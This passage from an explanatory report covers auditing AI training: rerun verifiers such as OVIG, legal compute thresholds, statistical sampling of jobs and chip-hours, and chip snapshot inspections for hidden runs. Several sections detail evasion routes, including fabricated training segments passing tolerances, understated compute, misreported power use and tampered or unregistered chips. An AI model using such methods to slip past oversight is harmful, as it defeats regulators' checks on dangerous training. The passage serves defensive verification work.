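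For image classifiers, whose calculations vary more between runs, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A high tolerance can let fabricated work pass. Nguyen and colleagues found a segment in which the trainer had done only 35 of 50 steps and made up the rest. It passed because its error, 0.58, was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. All the other fabricated runs that passed the rerun check in that test passed because the sample had missed the made-up segments.

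SciCheck also has a check that takes less compute and uses only statistics the trainer reports, such as the average size of the gradients (the adjustments training makes to the model). It can detect heavy tampering, but a trainer who copies statistics from genuine training can pass it. The statistical detectors Nguyen and colleagues tried could barely distinguish fabricated runs from genuine ones.

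OVIG compares gradients because a small difference in weights can hide a harmful change. Su and colleagues measured the differences between honest runs on ten types of graphics chip, recorded how they were spread over the model's parameters, and set the tolerance at three times those values. The system then caught every case in which the trainer skipped part of a batch, reused old gradients, lowered the precision or altered the data. These violations typically produced differences hundreds of times the tolerance or more.

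They also tested a trainer who knows the tolerance and tries to stay inside it. The trainer chose 100 answers that a small language model got right only narrowly, and tried to change them by adding a small push at each step. This changed 86% of the answers without any check, but none when the pushes had to stay within OVIG's tolerance. Over the attack's 100 steps, the pushes within tolerance together typically closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the right answer and the one the trainer wanted. If such pushes added up evenly over a million steps, they would close only about 14% of the typical gap, though some answers with narrower gaps might change.

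An older method that compares the overall distance between weights was much easier to evade. When the verifier reran 2,000 steps at a time, the same attack succeeded against the older method on every chosen answer in the language model, while OVIG still blocked it.

OVIG's tolerance depends on the setup used to measure it. In most tests, Su and colleagues reused it with different chips or settings and rejected almost no honest work. In the worst case, a tolerance measured on math problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments when applied to training on general instructions. At that rate, an honest trainer would have about a 76% chance of passing 25 checks, but only a 3.7% chance of passing 299. The auditor should measure the tolerance on the declared data and hardware, or use a stopping rule that allows for a few false alarms.

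## Auditing a reported compute total

Rerunning a few segments of training can show that a developer did the work it recorded. Regulators also want to know the total computation used, because several laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount. The developer usually supplies that figure.

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

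According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the chips. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the first method is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter needs about two operations to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 500 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens would take about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

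The second method is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieved on average. If 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second run for 90 days at 35% utilization, they also do about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

An auditor can compare the two estimates, but the developer supplies most of the inputs to both. The first formula also leaves out work such as generating training data, and it needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses this difficulty with complex designs and the need for standard methods.

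Outsiders can check the chips and hours in the second formula more easily than the utilization. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could probably work out how much compute a customer used from the billing records and basic technical data they already have. That helps less when a developer runs its own data centers.

### The thresholds in December 2026

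The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and give its compute estimate to two significant figures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

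California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and its law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Illinois and New York chose the same threshold. The Illinois law and New York's amended law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress had not enacted a comprehensive federal framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

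South Korea's law has been in force since 22 January 2026. It uses 10^26 FLOP as one of several criteria, and the government is generally deferring fines during 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

Illinois will also require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). But the law covers only developers with a model above the threshold, so a developer could also avoid the audit by falsely reporting a total below it.

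California may eventually make such reports easier to check. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year and aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

The EU accepts an estimate if the developer's best judgment is that it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. The auditor has to know whether to test that the report is accurate to within 30% or that the model took less than 10^25 FLOP, since the first claim can be true when the second is false. No technical standard specifies the method either. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission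 had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Why large jobs should be drawn more often

Suppose a compute report lists 1,000 jobs, and the main training run accounts for 80% of the total. If the auditor draws 50 jobs uniformly at random, the sample has a 95% chance of missing the main run, in which case the auditor will have checked at most 20% of the compute.

Financial auditors solve this by making each item's chance of selection proportional to its value. In the example, the first draw would have an 80% chance of picking the main run. An auditor who wanted certainty could instead check the jobs from largest to smallest and stop when the rest were too small to matter. Shekhar and colleagues show that random draws let the auditor stop much earlier if the auditor accepts a small chance of error.

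Their risk-limiting financial audit starts with a list of transactions. If a transaction has a reported value M and a true value M*, its misstated share is

f = |M* − M| / M.

Each transaction's weight, π, is its reported value, M, divided by the sum of all the reported values. The misstated share of the whole list is the sum of π × f over every transaction, where f is the misstated share of that transaction's reported value. Suppose a compute report lists three jobs at 60, 30 and 10 units, but they really used 60, 27 and 5. Their misstated shares are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and the overall share is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 8%.

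This audit estimates the overall share, whereas an election audit tests an announced result. Auditors stop sampling when the 95% confidence sequence for that share is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide.

### Bets with importance weights

To build the confidence sequence, the auditor keeps a separate betting score for each possible value m of the overall misstated share. Every score starts at 1, and after draw t it becomes

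Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(Zₜ − μₜ)],

where

Zₜ = f × π/q.

Here q is the chance this draw had of picking the job it did, λₜ is the size of the bet, and μₜ is m minus the misstatement already found. The ratio π/q, called an importance weight, corrects for unequal chances of selection.

If the auditor makes the first draw from the three jobs above with equal chances, q is 1/3 for each. The importance weights are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so Z would be 0, 0.09 or 0.15. These average 8%, the true share. A bet against the true value is therefore fair, so by Ville's inequality the auditor can rule out every m whose score reaches 20. The remaining values form the current range.

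The correction works for any selection chances above zero, but poorly chosen ones slow the audit. In the report with 1,000 jobs, equal chances would give the main run an importance weight of 800, so Z could be as high as 800. An auditor betting that the misstatement is low would have to risk very little on each draw to keep a single bad result from pushing the score below zero. If the chances are proportional to size, every weight on the first draw is 1 and Z can't exceed 1. Shekhar and colleagues show that this choice allows the largest bets.

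The auditor can also narrow the range by arithmetic. If the auditor has checked jobs that make up 90% of the total compute and found misstatements worth 2% of the total, the misstated share of the total must be between 2% and 12%.

### Using an AI score that nobody has validated

An auditor may have a model that reads the documents for each job and predicts what share of it the developer misstated. If the predictions were perfect, the auditor would do best to draw jobs in proportion to the amount misstated in each, π × f, which is the job's size times the share misstated. Shekhar and colleagues recommend using the predicted share in place of f only if the auditor knows that every prediction is within a fixed percentage of the truth.

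Without that assurance, the auditor should not use the score to choose which jobs to draw. If the average score is 0.1 and a badly misstated job scores 0.001, that job is 100 times less likely to be drawn than if jobs were drawn in proportion to size, and its importance weight is 100. A job with a score of zero could never be drawn.

Instead, the auditor draws in proportion to size and uses the score to reduce the noise in the results, by replacing Zₜ with

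Zₜ + βₜ × (S − average S).

S is the score of the job drawn, and the average is the expected value of S for that draw. The added term averages zero even if the scores are uninformative, so the bets stay fair. The auditor sets βₜ from earlier draws. If the scores are unrelated to the real errors, βₜ shrinks toward zero and their effect on the audit fades.

Shekhar and colleagues simulated audits in which large transactions were 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones. Sampling transactions in proportion to their size gave narrower ranges than sampling them with equal probability in all four cases, especially when only a few transactions were large. When the auditor sampled with equal probability and didn't use the arithmetic limits, getting a range 5 points wide required checking every transaction.

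Scores within 10% of the truth reduced the work further when the auditor used them to choose the draws. The researchers also made less reliable scores by mixing the true values with random numbers. When the mix was 90% truth, using the scores as a correction clearly reduced the number of checks, but the reduction shrank as they added noise. These simulations used invented transactions, so they show that good scores can reduce the number of checks, but not how good a real model's scores would be.

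### Developers have a reason to understate

Shekhar and colleagues assume that f is never more than 1. That makes sense for the sales receipts they have in mind, where the worst case is that none of the reported money arrived. But a developer near a compute threshold would want to report too little, and the true size of a job can be many times the reported size.

Suppose a report lists thousands of jobs with a total of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. One job is reported as 10^23 FLOP but actually used 3 × 10^25, so the true total is about 1.1 × 10^26, above California's threshold. For that job f is 299, which could push a betting score far below zero and void the guarantee. The auditor is also unlikely to find the job, because jobs are drawn in proportion to reported size and understating it lowers its chance of selection. Each draw has a 1 in 800 chance of picking it, so 50 draws would miss it about 94%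 of the time.

The auditor could allow for values of f up to 1,000, but would then have to make very small bets and check far more jobs. Giving every job an equal chance of selection wouldn't solve the problem either, because a sample can easily miss one job among thousands.

### Sampling chip-hours instead of jobs

A chip's peak speed limits how much computation it can do, regardless of what the developer reports. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The auditor can therefore list every hour of every chip and sample from that list.

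With 20,000 chips running for 90 days, the list has 43.2 million chip-hours. At full speed throughout, the chips would do 1.56 × 10^26 operations, so the claim "these chips did fewer than 10^26 operations" means that their average utilization was below 64.3%. Each chip-hour's utilization is a number between 0 and 1, and the auditor tests a claim about the average, as with the agent log.

The auditor still selects large jobs more often, because they use more chip-hours. But a job's chance of selection now depends on the chip-hours it actually used, so the developer can't lower it by under-reporting the job's size. If the chips are of different types, the auditor can draw each chip-hour with probability proportional to the chip's peak speed.

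Sometimes the auditor doesn't need a sample. Even at full speed, these chips couldn't reach 10^26 operations in 57 days, so an accurate count of the chips and days would be enough to rule out a total that high.

For a sample of fixed size n, Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that the sample average will be too low by ε or more:

P(sample average ≤ true average − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to 5% gives n = 1.5/ε². If the true utilization is 35%, the gap to the limit is 29.3 percentage points, and the auditor needs about 18 draws. If utilization is 62%, the gap is 2.3 points, and the auditor needs about 2,800 draws.

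These figures assume that the sample average equals the true average. In practice, the sample average will often be somewhat higher, and the developer will then fail at that sample size. The fourth column of the table gives a number of draws that ensures at least a 95% chance of passing, however utilization varies between chip-hours. The last column gives the average number of draws needed with well-chosen bets if half the chip-hours are 10 points above the average utilization and half are 10 points below.

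| True utilization | Total operations | Draws by Hoeffding's bound | Draws for a 95% chance of passing | Average draws with bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 18 | 70 | About 6 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 74 | 293 | About 10 |
| 62% | 9.6 × 10^25 | About 2,800 | About 11,300 | About 115 |

The Commission uses 50% utilization in its examples, so the middle row may be the most typical. The betting method needs far fewer draws here because Hoeffding's bound must hold even for chips that are always either idle or at full speed. If the chips did behave like that and averaged 62%, the betting method would also need about 2,600 draws.

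### What the 18 draws take for granted

The chips' activity can be correlated as long as the auditor draws the chip-hours independently. Thousands of chips in one training run speed up, slow down and stop together, so 18 chips read in the same hour would give little more information than one draw, like actions from the same session. Hoeffding's bound also holds if the auditor never draws the same chip-hour twice, but only for a sample size fixed in advance, so an auditor who wants to stop early needs a betting score.

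The peak speed must be one that the chips cannot exceed. The Commission counts every operation equally, however precise the numbers are, and California counts integer operations as well. The Commission's guidelines give Nvidia's H100 chip a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, but the same chip can do about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. If the chips in the example could also double their speed, their maximum would be 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and their average utilization would have to be below 32.2%. Chips that did 5.4 × 10^25 operations would have an average utilization of 17.5%, and by Hoeffding's bound the auditor would need 70 draws instead of 18.

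The auditor also needs a trustworthy record of what a chip did in a past hour. Someone must have made that record at the time and committed to it before the sample was drawn. Rerunning a job can show how many operations the declared work takes, but not whether the chip did other work in the same hour.

Random errors in the readings mostly cancel out, but a consistent error doesn't. If the readings might be 5% too low, the auditor has to lower the limit from 64.3% to 61.1%. The developer at 35% would then need 23 draws by Hoeffding's bound, but the developer at 62% could no longer expect a certificate, even if the readings were accurate. The 5% margin is much tighter than the 30% the EU allows in a developer's own estimate.

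A missing reading should count as a full-speed hour, for the same reason that election auditors count a missing ballot against the winner. If a tenth of the readings were missing and the rest averaged 35%, the auditor would have to treat the average as 41.5% and would need 29 draws. With an average of 62%, the developer could lose only about 6% of its readings.

The list also has to include every chip the developer used, which a sample from the list can't show.

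### Which work counts toward a model

The claim so far covers all the work on these chips, but the laws set thresholds for a single model. If the chips did fewer than 10^26 operations in total over the 90 days, no model can have used more than that on them in that period. The developer might still have trained the model on other chips or in an earlier period, so the claim has to cover those too.

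This shortcut doesn't help with the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose the chips did 5.4 × 10^25 operations, and the developer reports training six models with 0.9 × 10^25 each. Every model is under the threshold only if the developer has divided the work correctly. The Commission treats everything a developer does after a large pre-training run (the first, general stage of training) as part of the same model. If two of the six are later versions of one pre-trained model, they count as one model with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

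The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table shows how it applies this rule to work that a developer might be tempted to leave out.

| Counts toward the model | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning after the main run | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
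| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| Any other computation that directly updates the model | Training a separate model that scores its answers |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Repeated calculations that save memory |

An auditor could know exactly what a chip did during a sampled hour and still not know whether that hour counts toward the reported total. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 is counted. If the developer instead decides that the whole exercise failed and discards the results, none of that compute is counted, even though the chips may have done exactly the same work.

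Whether a run counts toward the total can also change later. An exploratory run need not count, but if the developer starts a new model from its weights six months later, the compute used to train those weights must be included. Linked checkpoints, like those in OVIG, could help the auditor trace where a model's weights came from, but they wouldn't show what the developer learned from an experiment or whether it used the resulting data elsewhere.

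Developers don't have to count repeated calculations, so the chips' utilization can be higher than the official total implies. An auditor who counts every operation may therefore refuse to certify a true claim, though overcounting won't lead them to certify a false one. A developer near the limit would need records that separate the repeated work from the rest.

The rules for what counts toward the total also differ between places. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private training data. Under the Commission's rules, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. California's definition includes the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention generating data. The developer could argue that its California total is 9 × 10^25, just under the state's threshold.

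A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of each of these amounts, but a regulator or court has to decide which ones to add together. The auditor can help by sorting the sampled chip-hours into categories and reporting a range for each. If the total is below the threshold even with every disputed category included, the auditor can certify the claim without waiting for a ruling.

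## Finding compute that was not reported

A developer can hide a training run by leaving it out of the compute report. An auditor who samples the report will never find that run, just as a sample of an agent's log will never include an action that wasn't logged. But the hidden run still needs chips, which an inspector can count, so the auditor should draw the sample from a list of the hardware.

A large run would occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks and leave traces on many of them. A small sample can therefore show that such a run probably didn't happen on the listed chips.

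### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the auditor subtracts the chip-hours used by verified jobs from a developer's total and checks whether the remainder is enough for a large training run. If it isn't, no undeclared run of that size took place on those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data center operators keep a registry of what their chips did, and that a verifier rerun parts of the declared jobs in a data center both sides trust.

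The 20,000 chips from the previous section provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, or 6.4% of the total. If verified jobs fully account for more than 93.6% of the total, too few chip-hours remain for such a run. The auditor could test this by drawing chip-hours at random. At a 5% risk limit, 46 draws would be enough if verified jobs fully accounted for every one.

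A bigger developer has to account for its chips much more precisely. With 100,000 chips running for a year, the same run would take only 0.3% of the chip-hours, and the auditor would need 944 clean draws. Measurement error then matters more than sample size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that Meta's training speed for its Llama 3 model varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. For this developer, an unexplained 1% of chip-hours could hide three runs of 10^25 FLOP.

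The auditor also has to know how much of each chip-hour the declared job needed. One option is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken if the developer had run it efficiently. Suppose the 20,000 chips did 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work at 35% utilization, but the auditor thinks a good engineer could have reached 50%. At 50%, the work needs 30 million chip-hours, which leaves 13.2 million unexplained, enough for another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An honest but inefficient developer would therefore fail this check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

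Alternatively, the auditor can estimate the total number of operations from the power the chips drew. But the amount of work chips do with the same power varies with the temperature, the clock speed and the type of calculation. Suppose that, on the same power, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer that gives each server the job it does best gets 200 units of each job. It can then claim that each server did the other job, report 100 units of each, and hide half of the work.

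The auditor could also compare each hour's power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. A cheat might evade this check by squeezing a job into fewer hours while keeping the pattern. All three methods measure the chips from outside, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that such methods will work best where a small undeclared share of compute isn't a major concern.

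### Snapshots on the chips

The idea of looking for undeclared training on the chips themselves goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from 2022. Shavit's design doesn't account for every chip-hour. Instead, each chip keeps occasional evidence of what it was doing, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips:

1. Governments track every AI chip from the factory to its owner and keep a registry of who has which chip.
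2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the model weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of them. If the times were predictable, a developer could load fake weights just beforehand.
3. For every training run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints, and gives hashes of it to the inspectors.
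4. Inspectors draw chips at random from the registry. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for physical tampering.
5. The developer must produce a transcript that explains each snapshot. A computer cluster that both sides trust reruns parts of the training and reports only whether the transcript passed.

A snapshot that the developer can't explain is evidence of an undeclared run. The developer has to keep transcripts of small runs too, because each chip holds only a piece of the model, and that piece doesn't show how long training lasted.

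A false transcript could defeat the design. For example, a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Developers could also commit to their training data in advance, but that is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data as it trains. Shavit left open how to prove that a transcript can't be forged. Newer designs that rerun training segments, such as OVIG, have made some progress on this problem.

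### How many chips to inspect

Shavit gives the number of chips that inspectors must examine in each inspection period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each period |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day |
| T | Length of the run, in days |
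| C | Total number of chips in the registry |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| Tₘ | Length of an inspection period, in days |

The run needs H/a chip-days. Spread over T days, that takes H/(aT) chips, so a chip drawn at random from all C chips is one of them with probability H/(aTC). Inspecting that chip exposes the run only if the chip also saved a snapshot during the inspection period. Snapshots occur at random, f per day on average, so the probability of at least one in a period of Tₘ days is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). The product of these two probabilities is the chance that one inspection exposes the run. The usual detection formula then gives the number of inspections needed over the whole run, and multiplying that number by Tₘ/T gives the number needed in each period.

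One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second. The run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the developer has 100,000 chips, the run uses 0.314% of them. With 0.1 snapshots a day and 30-day periods, 95% of the chips in the run will have a snapshot after one period, so each inspection has a 0.298% chance of exposing the run. The auditor needs 771 inspections a year, or about 63 per period, for a 90% chance of catching it, and about 1,003 a year for the 95% chance that a 5% risk limit requires. Shavit's caption gives T as 30 days, but the number of inspections fits a run of 365 days.

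Shavit's guarantee applies to runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't show that a run exceeded H, since the developer could have stopped there. To catch runs of size H with the same probability, inspectors have to halve H in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

The world now has far more than 100,000 AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It also lists the training limits in four proposed international agreements, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table applies Shavit's formula to the 20.2 million chips, treating each as an H100 and keeping his other assumptions. The last column uses his estimate that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year.

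| Size of run, FLOP | Chips needed for a year | Share of all chips | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 | 0.00016% | 1.54 million | 1,540 |
| 10^25 | 317 | 0.0016% | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10^26 | 3,170 | 0.016% | 15,400 | 15 |
| 10^27 | 31,700 | 0.16% | 1,540 | 2 |

The number of inspections needed is roughly 2.4 divided by the run's share of the chips, so finding a run with one-tenth the share takes ten times as many inspections. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

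A regulator that only has to check one developer can inspect far fewer chips. If the developer has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 76 a year to find a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law.

All these figures assume that the hidden run uses its chips at full speed. At 35% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need 906 chips for a year instead of 317, and inspectors would have to check 54,000 chips instead of 154,000. If every chip were instead three times as fast, the run would need a third as many, and inspectors would have to check about 463,000.

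A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. With half as many chips, each inspection is half as likely to find one of them, but the run lasts through twice as many inspections. Shavit calculates that stretching a run up to 100 times its length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Shortening the run makes detection more likely. If the developer with 100,000 chips finished the example run in ten days on 11,500 chips, only 63% of those 11,500 would have a snapshot, but the 63 inspections in those ten days would still catch the run about 99% of the time.

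### Chips that inspectors don't know about

The calculation applies only to chips in the registry, and inspecting more of them would not reveal a run on chips outside it. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the rest are also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these and could connect them, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 33 days at 35% utilization.

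Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends starting with declarations by owners and physical counts, then using cameras and controlled exits to make sure chips don't leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin with several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies. It also considers sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter, because smelters already use so much power that they could conceal a data center.

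New chips are easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore register new chips as they leave the factory, but they would still have to find the old ones.

Satellite images can reveal large data centers but not small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, which could do 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days at 35% utilization. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. If the owner hides a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed.

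Inspectors can also sample the registry to check that chips are where their owners say they are. If about 3,000 sampled entries were all correct, inspectors could conclude, at a 5% risk limit, that fewer than 0.1% of the listed chips are missing. But 0.1% of 20.2 million is 20,200 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about six days at full speed. To show that fewer than 317 chips are missing, inspectors would have to check about 191,000 entries and find them all correct. If an owner can't produce a chip drawn in the sample, inspectors should count it against the owner, like a phantom ballot.

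A developer could also hide training on chips that are exempt from taking snapshots. Some chips would have to be exempt because AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit found no reliable way to distinguish this work from training. If a developer with 100,000 chips could exempt 5% of them, those 5,000 chips could finish the 115,000-chip-day run in 23 days. A regulator who allows exemptions has to verify the exempt work in some other way, or limit the connections between exempt chips so that they can't train a large model together.

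### Tampering and shared runs

Shavit assumes that a determined government could defeat the security features of a chip in its possession, so the design relies on inspectors noticing the damage afterward. If they recognize only half of the tampered chips they inspect, they need about 1,540 inspections instead of 771. If they can't recognize tampering at all, more inspections don't help.

Hardware security has a discouraging record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. It also cites an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't fix such flaws after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

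Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Suppose ten owners, each with 100,000 chips, contribute about 31 chips apiece to the example run. If inspectors check only one owner, 771 inspections have about a 21% chance of exposing the run. If they check all ten at the same rate, the chance returns to 90%, but that takes 7,710 inspections. An international inspector would therefore have to sample from all the owners' chips as a single pool.

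Inspectors draw chips from the registry wherever the chips are, so splitting a run among many buildings doesn't defeat the design. It does give inspectors more reason to cover small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on a large run, so it recommends tracking chips rather than data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring at the level of only 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a year can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of that proposal's training limit.

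Shavit's design does not cover consumer graphics cards. In 2023, their slow connections made them a poor choice for large training runs. A leading gaming card could exchange data with other chips at 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Koopmanschap and Barten expect slow connections to matter less with training methods that need less communication between chips.

### What later designs changed

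*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two problems that Shavit's design handles together. One is undeclared work on known chips, which compute accounting can address. The other is hidden chips, which inspectors have to find through supply-chain records, inspections and people who know about the chips. Cankaya and colleagues use network taps to address the first problem and leave hidden chips out of scope.

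The 2025 proposal also relies less on the chips' own security. Power meters and other external devices can monitor existing chips, and engineers can design these devices for security rather than speed. The proposal adds whistleblower programs and staff interviews as independent checks, because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But fewer people may know about a hidden run as AI takes over more of the engineering.

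*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing every AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that continuously monitors everything going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret key that the second processor uses to sign its reports. These processors could combine their records to prove that a model's training stayed below a compute limit without revealing the exact amount used. Inspectors would no longer need random snapshots, although they might still sample the enclosures to check for tampering.

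*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of this device in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Engineers also can't add the device to chips that nobody has found.

A simpler option is to prevent large runs by limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an external link too slow for sharing training updates. The group could still answer customers' text questions. Inspectors could verify the wiring with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. But the limits might block legitimate work with images or video, and new training methods might need too little communication for the limits to stop them.

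### Cost, secrecy and cooperation

Inspectors may be a fairly small part of the cost. When one chip pauses to save a snapshot, all the other chips in the run may have to wait. Taking fewer snapshots reduces these delays but requires more inspections. Going from one snapshot every ten days to one every 100 would raise the number of inspections from 771 to about 2,830. Developers also have to store checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each, and someone has to pay for the reruns. Shavit thinks developers would accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than 20%, and suggests looking for cheaper checks that lead to full reruns only when something seems wrong. Putting an external sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of them, while using one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

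Secrecy is a harder problem because a transcript contains the model's weights, training data and code, which may be among a company's or government's most closely guarded secrets. Shavit proposes giving inspectors only hashes and having a trusted cluster do the checking. Both sides would have to trust that cluster, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspector could supply and secure the computers while the developer controls what leaves the building. But if the inspector needs the developer's type of chip to reproduce the results and doesn't trust its manufacturer, the chip may be compromised.

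Petrie and colleagues would make their design open source so that rivals could examine it. But the device could be set to stop a chip that doesn't install regular updates, for example every three months, and whoever controlled the updates could then shut down a rival's computers. One safeguard is to require several countries to approve any change to the rules.

None of this works if a country or developer refuses to let inspectors in. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A regulator can write that rule into law for companies, but a government that refuses may have to be persuaded or threatened with sanctions. For countries that agree, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

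Even a successful system would become less useful as training methods improve, because developers could build equally dangerous models with less compute and regulators would have to look for smaller runs. Each tenfold reduction in compute means ten times as many inspections, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no fixed limit will work indefinitely. It proposes using verification to oversee the most advanced models, which would give society time to prepare defenses before others can build equivalent models with a few hundred chips.
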